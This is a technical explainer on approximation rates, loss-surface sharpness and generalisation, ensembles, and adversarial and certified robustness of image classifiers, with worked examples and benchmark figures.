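For a target with r derivatives and d inputs, the worst-case error of a polynomial with N coefficients falls like N^(−r/d). Mao and Xu list the same rate for kernels of limited smoothness, and N^(−2/d) for piecewise-linear functions on a fixed grid, whose rate doesn't improve when the target has more than two derivatives. DeVore and colleagues note that for such targets, the error of polynomials and splines on uniform grids is often within a constant factor of the best that any set of N fixed functions can achieve.

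The exponent r/d shrinks as the dimension d grows. With r = 2, halving the error requires multiplying N by 2^(d/2), a factor of 2 for two inputs, 32 for ten and about 10^15 for a hundred. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes it to the exponentially many local pieces needed to cover a high-dimensional space.

### Barron's theorem

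Barron found a class of functions for which the rate does not depend on dimension. His condition concerns the waves that make up the function. If |f̂(ω)| is the amplitude at frequency ω, and ‖ω‖₁ is the sum of the absolute frequencies in all d coordinates, then the condition is

∫ ‖ω‖₁ |f̂(ω)| dω ≤ 1.

By Barron's theorem, some network with one hidden layer of n units then approximates f with a root mean square error of at most C/√n on a bounded domain. In the form given by DeVore and colleagues, C does not depend on d. Halving this bound takes four times as many units in any dimension. If the integral equals B instead of 1, the bound is BC/√n.

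The proof represents f as a weighted average of infinitely many suitably scaled units. If we draw n of these at random according to the weights and average them, the expected squared error falls like 1/n, as in an opinion poll. At least one choice of n units must have a squared error no larger than this expected value. *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (2025) notes that the resulting network depends on f, and that later work improved the exponent for the error itself from 1/2 to 1/2 + s/d, where s measures the assumed smoothness. The gain of s/d is small when the dimension d is high.

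Fixed functions can't match this rate on the whole class. Consider the waves cos(2πk·x) with ten inputs between 0 and 1, where each entry of k is a whole number from 0 to 4. There are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, of these waves, all orthogonal. An n-dimensional space of functions can capture, on average, at most a fraction n/9,800,000 of their squared size, so a million fixed functions miss about 90% of it. A ReLU network with about 640 units can approximate any one of these waves to within 2% by pointing all the units along k and using 16 straight pieces per cycle. Barron used a similar argument to prove that, for his class, the worst-case error with n fixed functions cannot fall faster than n^(−1/d).

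The same limit applies to a network in the NTK regime. With a million training examples, its prediction is a weighted sum of a million fixed functions, so it also misses about 90% of a typical wave, however wide the network is. An adaptive network can represent the wave, but it would have to find k during training. Learning parity shows how hard such a search can be for gradient descent.

Barron's condition is also more demanding than it looks. A function satisfies it, up to scale, if it has more than d/2 + 1 square-integrable derivatives, or at least 52 for a hundred inputs. Petersen and Zech note that under this kind of smoothness assumption, sums of N B-splines (smooth, bump-shaped splines) also achieve the N^(−1/2) rate. Mao and Xu show that even networks with fixed inner weights do slightly better than N^(−1/2) for targets with (d + 3)/2 derivatives. In both cases, the dimension drops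 out of the exponent because the required smoothness grows with the dimension. Adaptation helps most with functions that satisfy Barron's condition but lack this much smoothness, such as those that vary rapidly in a few unknown directions.

### Faster rates from deep networks

For targets with r derivatives, the error of deep ReLU networks can fall like N^(−2r/d), which doubles the classical exponent, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. DeVore and colleagues prove the simplest case, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant 1. A network with 11 units per layer and 16n + 2 layers approximates it with an error of at most 6/n², whereas the worst-case error with n equally spaced straight pieces is of order 1/n.

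The construction works on two scales:

1. Interpolate the function with n straight pieces.
2. Divide each piece into n short steps, and approximate the remaining error by a path that goes up or down by 2/n² at each step.
3. Store the n ups and downs for each piece as the binary digits of a single number.
4. For an input x, look up the number for its piece, read off the digits one at a time through the layers, and add up the steps as far as x.

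*The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2020) describes how the network extracts the digits. Doubling the binary number 0.1011 gives 1.011. The integer part is the first digit, and subtracting it leaves 0.011 for the next layers. ReLU units can approximate rounding down with a very steep ramp.

These weights depend discontinuously on the target. A tiny change to the target can turn the first step of a piece from up to down, which changes the first binary digit and moves the stored number by 1/2. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk explain that any exponent above r/d requires this discontinuity. Even with it, ReLU networks can't exceed 2r/d. DeVore and colleagues conclude that parameters that achieve the faster rate will be very hard to find numerically. So the theorem is poor evidence that gradient descent ever reaches such solutions.

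The gain also depends on ignoring how many digits each parameter needs. A standard 32-bit number has only 24 significant binary digits, so it can't store the steps of a piece once n exceeds 24. Mao and Xu therefore count bits. With B bits, no method's worst-case error can fall faster than B^(−r/d), and polynomials already achieve this rate up to a logarithmic factor. Mao and Xu's guarantee for deep networks is weaker, B^(−2r/(3d)), though they say a better construction might improve it. As an extreme example of why parameter counts are misleading, they give the formula θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With only three parameters, it can approximate any continuous function between 0 and 1 as closely as we like.

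For images, the doubled exponent would hardly matter. With 3,072 inputs and two derivatives, halving the error would still take 2^768 times as many parameters, instead of 2^1536 times as many. DeVore and colleagues say that results on classical smoothness can't explain the success of deep learning, and that theorists need to identify function classes closer to the actual tasks.

### Runge's example

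Approximation rates describe the error of the best function in a family within a bounded region. A model fitted to a few points may be far from the best one. Runge's example is the function 1/(1 + 25x²), a smooth hump of height 1, sampled at 11 equally spaced points from −1 to 1. Exactly one polynomial of degree 10 or less passes through all 11 points. It follows the hump fairly well in the middle, with an error of 0.04 at x = 0.1. But at x = 0.94 the polynomial equals 1.96, while the true value is 0.04.

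For this function, the error of the polynomial is exactly

5,524 x²(x² − 0.04)(x² − 0.16)(x² − 0.36)(x² − 0.64)(x² − 1) / (1 + 25x²).

The product of the factors multiplying 5,524 in the numerator is zero at the sample points. Between them, it is about 800 times larger at x = 0.94 than at x = 0.1, because most of the points are far from 0.94. Using more equally spaced points makes the problem worse, and with 21 the largest error is about 60. Crowding the points towards the ends reduces the error, to at most 0.11 with 11 points in the standard arrangement, called Chebyshev points.

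We can fit other families to the same 11 values. The natural cubic spline has no curvature at its two ends and continues beyond them in straight lines. The Gaussian kernel model has a bump at each sample point, and each bump falls to half its height at a distance of 0.2. The ReLU network has ten hidden units that switch on at −1, −0.8 and so on up to 0.8, and it joins the points with straight segments.

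| Model | Largest error from −1 to 1 | Value at x = 1.1 | Value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Polynomial | 1.92 | −26.7 | −122,000 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.022 | 0.030 | −0.050 |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| ReLU network | 0.067 | 0.028 | −0.063 |

The spline does well between the points because each sample value mainly affects the curve nearby. The effect of changing a value shrinks by a factor of about 3.7 with each interval. In the polynomial, every value affects the whole curve, and errors of 0.01 in the samples can move the polynomial by up to 0.3 near the ends.

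Much narrower bumps would leave the kernel model's prediction close to zero between the points. Wider bumps overlap more, which makes the columns of Φ nearly identical and the condition number large. As the width grows without limit, the kernel model converges to the polynomial, so Runge's problem returns.

Outside the range of the data, the Gaussian model looks best only because the true function fades to zero. If we add 1 to every sample value, the correct value at x = 2 becomes 1.01. The predictions of the spline and the ReLU network also rise by 1 and remain off by less than 0.1, while the Gaussian model still predicts almost exactly zero.

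The ReLU network also extrapolates differently on the two sides, although the data are symmetric. To the right of 1 it keeps falling along its last slope, while to the left of −1 all its units are off and it stays at 0.04. As with the toy functions f and g, other weights could fit the same points and extrapolate differently. For the spline and the kernel model, the points determine the whole curve once we have chosen the type of spline or the kernel.

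| Family | Squared-loss surface | Approximation with N parameters | Between the points | Beyond the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Convex, but very ill-conditioned with plain powers | N^(−r/d) | Can swing widely near the ends | Grow like their highest power |
| Splines with fixed knots | Convex | N^(−r/d), up to a limit on r set by the degree | Stay close to the data | Continue the end pieces, or straight lines for natural splines |
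| Kernels with fixed centres | Convex, but ill-conditioned when the bumps are wide | N^(−r/d) for kernels of limited smoothness | Depend on the width | Fade to zero if Gaussian |
| Linear splines with movable knots | Non-convex | Up to N^(−2) with one input, even for √x | Straight segments | Continue the end pieces |
| Very wide ReLU networks (NTK regime) | Nearly convex around the starting point | Same limits as other fixed bases | Depend on the kernel | Approach straight lines |
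| ReLU networks that adapt | Non-convex, with saddles and connected valleys | N^(−1/2) on Barron's class; up to N^(−2r/d) with discontinuous weights | Affine pieces, placed by training | Straight lines, with slopes that depend on training |

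## Does the minimum that training finds determine how the network behaves elsewhere?

A neural network, unlike a fixed-knot spline or a kernel model, usually has many minima with the same training loss, and the functions at these minima can differ. If flat minima always gave smooth functions, we could use the curvature of the loss surface to infer something about how a network behaves away from its training points.

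In the model y = abx, trained on one example at x = 1, a flat minimum can't give a steep function. The sharpness at a minimum is 2(a² + b²), which is at least 4|ab| because (|a| − |b|)² can't be negative. The function's slope is ab, so the size of the slope is at most a quarter of the sharpness.

### From parameter gradients to input gradients

A similar link exists in larger networks because the first layer multiplies its weights by the input. The output depends on the weight matrix W1 and the input x only through the product W1x, apart from the biases. Let δ be the gradient of the output with respect to this product. The gradient with respect to W1 then has length ‖δ‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x has length at most ‖W1‖‖δ‖. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, combine the two:

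‖gradient in x‖ ≤ (‖W1‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖gradient in W1‖.

If the network fits every training example exactly under squared loss with a factor of ½, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) equals the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to all the parameters. The average squared input gradient is therefore at most the trace times ‖W1‖², divided by the squared length of the shortest training input. For example, with a trace of 100, ‖W1‖ = 2 and inputs of length 10 or more, this average is at most 4.

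This bound covers only the slopes at the training points. Ma and Ying extend it to nearby inputs by assuming that the parameter gradient does not grow too fast around the minimum. Their bound on the test error also requires most test inputs to lie close to a training input, so it does not apply far from the data.

Ma and Ying found a strong correlation between the two kinds of gradient in experiments with a fully connected network on images of clothing and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Larger steps and smaller batches tended to reduce both.

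Gamba and colleagues extended the inequality to later layers and measured the curvature of the loss in the experiments where they varied the width. The trace of the Hessian and its largest eigenvalue both peaked near the interpolation threshold, as did the input gradients and the test error. Gamba and colleagues suggest that curvature is the main reason the input gradients rise and fall. But in most layers the distance of the weights from their initial values also peaked near the threshold. Since width changed all of these quantities together, the experiments can't separate the effect of curvature from the effects of the others.

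They also measured input gradients on random noise far from the training images. The gradients stayed bounded and again peaked near the threshold, so wide networks are smooth away from the data too. But a smooth function can still extrapolate badly, as the toy function g does.

### Large steps limit the kinks

Gradient descent with step size s can settle only at minima with a sharpness of at most 2/s. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, worked out what this implies for a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer. If the network fits the data exactly and none of its kinks falls on a training point, its function f satisfies

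∫ |f''(x)| q(x) dx ≤ 1/s − 1/2.

The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero except at its kinks, so the integral is a sum of the changes in slope at the kinks, each weighted by q(x) at that point. The weight q(x) is the smaller of two values of p² m √(1 + μ²), one computed from the training inputs to the right of x and the other from those to the left. For each side, p is the fraction of the training inputs on that side, m is their average distance from x, and μ is their average value.

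Mulayoff and colleagues show that any parameters that compute f have a sharpness of at least 1 + 2∫|f''(x)|q(x)dx. Stability requires the sharpness to be at most 2/s, and combining the two inequalities gives the bound. The first inequality holds even for the flattest parameters that compute f, as the lower bound 4|ab| does in the two-parameter model.

For training inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, q is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.0013 at x = 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the bound is 9.5, so a single kink can change the slope by at most 68 at the centre, but by up to about 7,000 at x = 0.8. Beyond the outermost training points, q is zero, so the bound doesn't limit how much a kink can change the slope. The toy functions f and g differ only in a kink at x = 2, at the edge of the training interval, so the bound does not favour either of them.

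Mulayoff and colleagues found the same contrast in their experiments. As they increased the step size, the function became smoother, particularly near the centre of the data. With a large step size, it was flat at the centre but still bent sharply outside the training range.

The 2024 paper *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* extends the bound to networks that do not fit the data exactly. It also shows that when the labels are noisy, every exact fit is a very sharp minimum. Large steps therefore prevent training from settling on a function that memorises the noise.

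In *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023) extended the bound to networks with several inputs. They also found a function that a network with two hidden layers can compute at a stable minimum, but that networks with one hidden layer can't approximate well at any stable minimum unless the step size shrinks towards zero. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that good approximations with one hidden layer exist, but gradient descent may be unable to settle at them.

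### Neural shattering in high dimensions

For a unit that is active on 1% of the training inputs, the factor p² is 2,500 times smaller than for a unit that is active on half of them. The rarely active unit can therefore have large weights without making the minimum much sharper.

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loophole widens as the input dimension d grows. Liang and colleagues assume that the training inputs are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The weight of a kink at distance t from the centre is then proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2). For t = 0.5, this factor is 0.125 in one dimension and 0.00024 in ten. The number of separate caps near the ball's surface also grows exponentially with d, and a ReLU unit can be active on one cap and zero everywhere else in the ball. A network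 can use such units to fit small groups of training points separately, which Liang and colleagues call neural shattering.

They prove that the gap between training and test error still shrinks as the number of examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where d is the input dimension. At that rate, halving the gap takes 45 times as much data in ten dimensions and about 10^15 times as much in a hundred. For solutions that minimise the loss plus a penalty on large weights (weight decay), the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving it takes about 16 times as much data in any dimension.

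Liang and colleagues also trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit ended up active on at most about 10% of the examples, and the mean squared error was 1.105. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all units stayed active and the error was 0.055. These figures make sense only as errors against the true function, although the paper calls them training errors. The noise had a variance of 1, so an error of 0.055 against the noisy labels would mean the second network had memorised them.

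The experiment shows that a flat minimum does not prevent overfitting in ten dimensions. The second run changed both the step size and the weight decay, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the step size. The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer and data that fill a ball, whereas photographs probably vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels.

### Rescaling the weights

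The bounds above imply that a flat minimum gives a smooth function, but a smooth function can also have a sharp minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's function. In the model y = abx, rescaling the minimum (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the sharpness from 4 to about 200. At (t, 1/t) the sharpness is 2(t² + 1/t²), which grows without limit as t increases. A sharp minimum is therefore no evidence of a rough function or of poor performance on new data.

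One reply is to measure each parameter change relative to the size of the parameter. This adaptive sharpness multiplies the Hessian's entry for parameters i and j by |w_i||w_j| before taking the largest eigenvalue. At every minimum of (ab − 1)², the result is 4(ab)² = 4. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) proves that adaptive sharpness is unchanged by any such rescaling that preserves the function.

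Weight decay instead deals with the problem by removing most of the rescaled copies from the set of minima. If we add 0.05(a² + b²) to the loss (ab − 1)², the penalty for a given product ab is smallest when a and b are equal in size. Only two minima remain, at a = b ≈ ±0.975, and both have the same curvature. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, prove that for a product of any number of scalar weights, all the global minima have the same Hessian eigenvalues, except at two special values of the target. When the eigenvalues are the same, sharpness can't distinguish between the minima.

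Classifiers pose a further problem that neither reply solves. For a classifier with logit gap wx and one training example at x = 1, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). Its second derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class.

| | w = 2 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the logit gap | 2 | 10 |
| Sharpness | 0.105 | 0.000045 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.42 | 0.0045 |

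The function becomes five times as steep, while both measures of sharpness fall. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that adaptive sharpness keeps falling towards zero as the logits grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly, so they also measured it after scaling the logits to a standard size.

### Does sharpness predict performance on new data?

Early experiments linked flat minima to better test results. In the largest of these, Jiang and co-authors compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the correlation it found between sharpness and test results as strong. However, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that two of the measures, which combined sharpness with the size of the weights, scored only 0.360 and 0.398. On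 this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a measure that scores 0.4 gets the order right in about 70% of comparisons.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger models, including 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings. Its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative, with or without scaled logits. Sharpness depended mainly on training settings such as the learning rate, which helped in some cases and hurt in others. In several cases, the sharper models did better on out-of-distribution images, which is the strongest evidence against using flatness to predict behaviour away from the data.

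Algorithms that seek flat minima can work even when flatness doesn't explain why. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In some settings, flatness provably implied good generalisation. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalised badly, and the algorithms found such solutions. In a third group, some of the flattest solutions also generalised badly, but the algorithms found ones that generalised well, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

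More recent papers propose better measures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that its new measure correlated more strongly than the alternatives with the gap between training and test loss, for example with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. But the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the comparison used the value that gave the highest correlation. This favours the new measure, so the result needs to be tested with the parameter fixed in advance.

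Cheng and colleagues combined four measures of sharpness with four of complexity, without specifying a formula. They compared pairs of networks in which one was lower on both measures, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between training and test loss. Suitable combinations worked well in most settings but left some unexplained. Sharpness often predicted the gap much better when they measured it by the rise in loss over a larger distance instead of by the curvature at a single point. The most reliable complexity measure was the size of the network's logits on a fixed set of inputs, which depends only on the function the network computes and not on how its parameters represent it.

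### Equal loss, different functions

Two minima with the same training loss can give different functions even when training starts from the same weights. Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network with a fixed step size, then repeated the run but tripled the step size near the minimum. The loss jumped, and training settled at another minimum. Both functions passed through the training points, but the second was smoother between them.

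If two classifiers are both 95% accurate on inputs like the test data, they disagree on at most 10% of those inputs, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. Their test accuracy doesn't limit how much they disagree on inputs from another source.

D'Amour and co-authors call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on some kinds of corrupted images, such as pixelated ones.

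Fort and co-authors found that image classifiers trained from different random starting weights had similar accuracy but made different mistakes, whereas networks from the later stages of a single training run made similar predictions. Predictions change even along the low-loss paths between separately trained networks, so mode connectivity does not mean that the connected networks compute the same function.

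### What ensembles gain from disagreement

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. For squared error, its gain follows from an identity:

error of the average = average error − variance of the predictions.

Suppose the correct value is 9 and two networks predict 6 and 10. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The mean of their predictions, 8, has a squared error of 1. Averaging the predictions therefore reduces the error by 4, which is their variance. If the networks all make the same prediction, the variance is zero and averaging does not reduce the error. Networks from separate runs make better ensembles than networks from different stages of the same run, provided that they are equally accurate, because their predictions differ more.

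The toy functions show that averaging can't correct an error the networks share. Their prediction at x = 10 is 8c − 8, where training leaves the weight c at its initial value. If the initial values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the predictions have a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 4. The same networks agree exactly on the training interval, so this large spread is a useful warning that training hasn't determined the prediction at x = 10. But if the correct answer is 0, a single network has an expected squared error of 64 + 16 = 80, where the 64 comes from the shared error and the 16 from the spread. Averaging 100 networks reduces only the spread's contribution, to 0.16, which leaves an expected squared error of 64.16.

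With an initial standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions would differ by only about 0.08, so the ensemble would indicate almost no uncertainty even though its answer was wrong. The spread depends on how we initialise the networks as well as on what the data leave undetermined.

Real networks can share errors too. Kumar's tanh and sigmoid networks made almost the same wrong prediction for the settlement in year 10, because both kinds of unit level off. Their agreement came from this shared assumption, so it was not independent evidence about the soil. Training more networks of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the typical prediction for that architecture and training procedure.

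## How far can sensitivity to small changes be reduced?

Since one perturbation can fool several separately trained networks, averaging their predictions is not a reliable defence. Researchers have therefore tried to make individual classifiers less sensitive. Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed inputs. A 1-Lipschitz network's output never changes by more than its input does. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer.

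1-Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing give each input a certified radius, a distance within which the predicted class provably stays the same. Adversarial training provides no such guarantee. We can only measure how often known attacks succeed, and a stronger attack may succeed more often.

### Training on the worst perturbation

Instead of the average loss on the examples, adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each example:

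min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the parameters, and δ is any perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than ε. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or eight brightness steps.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, approximate the inner maximum as follows:

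1. Start from a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Change every pixel value by 2/255 with the fast gradient sign method.
3. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times in total, then update the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, estimate that a training step that searches for the worst perturbation takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They also point out that the search may miss that perturbation, so training minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

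For a linear classifier, we can find the maximum exactly. The worst perturbation lowers the correct class's lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier example, a large feature averages ±1 and a tiny one averages ±0.01. If the adversary can change each by 0.02, each unit of weight on the tiny feature adds 0.01 to the average lead but lets the adversary lower it by 0.02, so adversarial training sets this weight to zero.

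| Weights on the large and tiny features | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 400 | 98.7% | 9% |
| 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 83.6% |

### Measured robustness in 2026

The RobustBench leaderboard compares defended networks using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, these attacks reduce an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.78% to 0.0%. An adversarially trained network from 2018 has 87.14% accuracy without attack and 44.04% under attack. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues reaches 93.68% without attack and 73.71% under attack. It still led the CIFAR-10 list in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first.

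ImageNet tests usually allow half as large a change, ε = 4/255. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the leading network on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 78.80% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 62.12%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher AutoAttack accuracy of 71.0% for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

These scores are upper limits on true robust accuracy, since an untried attack might succeed where the four standard ones failed. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that any known test has produced. One entry modifies the leading CIFAR-10 network after training and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be a record. An attack adapted to the modification lowers that to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Bunzel's ImageNet figure of 62.12% is an AutoAttack score, so it could also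 fall.

### Would more data and larger networks be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas that predict the adversarial loss. With perfect synthetic images, one of them is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The constant E is the loss that remains however large both become. They used these formulas to choose the size of their record network, which they trained on 300 million different synthetic images.

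The fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the data and covers only one family of networks and one training method. It is good evidence that simply scaling up this method is impractical, but weaker evidence for exactly where accuracy would level off.

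To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that the record network got wrong. On average, they classified about 64% correctly, 25 percentage points less than for the unperturbed versions. If people got all the other images right, their accuracy on the full perturbed test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

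So part of the apparent failure comes from the benchmark, which counts only the original label as correct, even when the image no longer shows that object. But the comparison with people is limited, because only three researchers took part and the perturbations were designed to fool the network. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool them.

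### Is the loss of ordinary accuracy necessary?

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on unperturbed images than the best ordinary ones. The leading adversarially trained network scores 93.68% on CIFAR-10 and 78.80% on ImageNet, while the best ordinary networks score 99.5% and 91.0%. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

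In the example with two features, the most robust classifier must lose some accuracy. The adversary can shift the tiny feature by 0.01 and give it the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier can use it to tell them apart. If photographs contain many features that are predictive but fragile, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, a classifier that stops using them must also lose accuracy unless other features carry the same information.

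People recognise most perturbed images, which suggests that the visible content is usually enough to identify the class. Results on CIFAR-10 also improved between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary accuracy rising by 6.5 percentage points and robust accuracy by 29.7. The 2024 network was larger and was trained on far more images, which suggests that much of the earlier loss of accuracy came from too little data or capacity.

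A shortage of data is a plausible cause. Mandal and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that robust learning can require many more labelled examples than ordinary learning. They also describe robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training set while performance on perturbed test images gets worse.

Bunzel found two robust networks that outperformed their matched ordinary baselines by about 0.4 points each. This is only weak evidence that the accuracy loss can disappear, because the ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe. Some loss is probably unavoidable when fragile features carry information that no other features do, but nobody has shown that it must be as large as it is now.

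### Building a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. But a matrix with norm 1 can still shrink vectors in most directions. If 20 layers each shrink a difference between two inputs by 10%, only 12% of it is left at the output, and the margins become small.

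Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep the weights orthogonal during training. One adds a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², where I is the identity matrix, but this makes W only approximately orthogonal. Another computes W as exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so gradient descent can update θ freely. In the 2 × 2 case, θ − θᵀ contains one free number, which is the angle by which W rotates vectors. A third approach adjusts each training step so that W stays orthogonal.

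ReLU still shortens vectors, because it replaces negative entries with zero. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), and the output layer adds the two numbers after ReLU. Each layer has norm √2, so we must divide each by √2. The result is |x|/2, which is only half as steep as the constraint allows.

The GroupSort activation solves this by sorting small groups of entries instead of setting any to zero. It turns the pair (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, which has the same length. Subtracting the second entry from the first and dividing by √2 gives |x| exactly. Anil and co-authors proved that suitably constrained GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof applies when distance is measured by the largest change in any input, and does not immediately carry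 over to ordinary Euclidean distance. Later work proved a similar result for 1-Lipschitz residual networks that use ReLU.

### From margin to certified radius

Let F be the vector of logits and L a known upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. If the input moves by a distance r, F moves by at most Lr. The gap between the logits of classes i and j is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the gap changes by at most √2 Lr. The predicted class can't change until the gap to some other class reaches zero, which gives

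certified radius = margin / (√2 L).

With L = 1, a margin of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.6/1.414 ≈ 0.42. The calculation needs only one run of the network.

We can infer little about robustness from the margin unless we know that L is small. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier had a much smaller margin and a certified radius of 0.24. Khromov and Singh found an upper bound on L of about 10^27 for an untrained ResNet50. With that bound, even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about 10^−26.

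A 1-Lipschitz network can also have tiny margins, so training has to enlarge them. One method subtracts √2 Lε from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy, which penalises any example that the network does not certify at radius ε. Because the Lipschitz constant is fixed, scaling up all the logits can't lower this loss, so training has to move the decision boundary away from the examples.

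### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest values among the 1-Lipschitz networks it compares. Its CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and used extra synthetic training images. Its ImageNet networks have two billion parameters, and each was trained for one of the two radii.

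| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 ≈ 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 ≈ 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The loss of ordinary accuracy is much larger on ImageNet, where these networks score 34 to 50 points below the best ordinary model. Larger networks help, in keeping with the law of robustness, but they also need more data. Without synthetic images, enlarging the CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

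We can't compare the certified 81.7% directly with the measured 73.71%, because they refer to different perturbations. The certificates cover perturbations up to a given Euclidean length, while the AutoAttack test limits the change to each pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, about twelve times the smallest radius in the table. A radius of 0.42 covers a change of only about two brightness steps if every value changes, but 108 steps if only one does, which the AutoAttack test does not allow.

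One older CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64% and a proven accuracy of 32.24% for perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. No attack within that limit can reduce its accuracy below 32.24%, but its accuracy on unperturbed images is only 44.73%.

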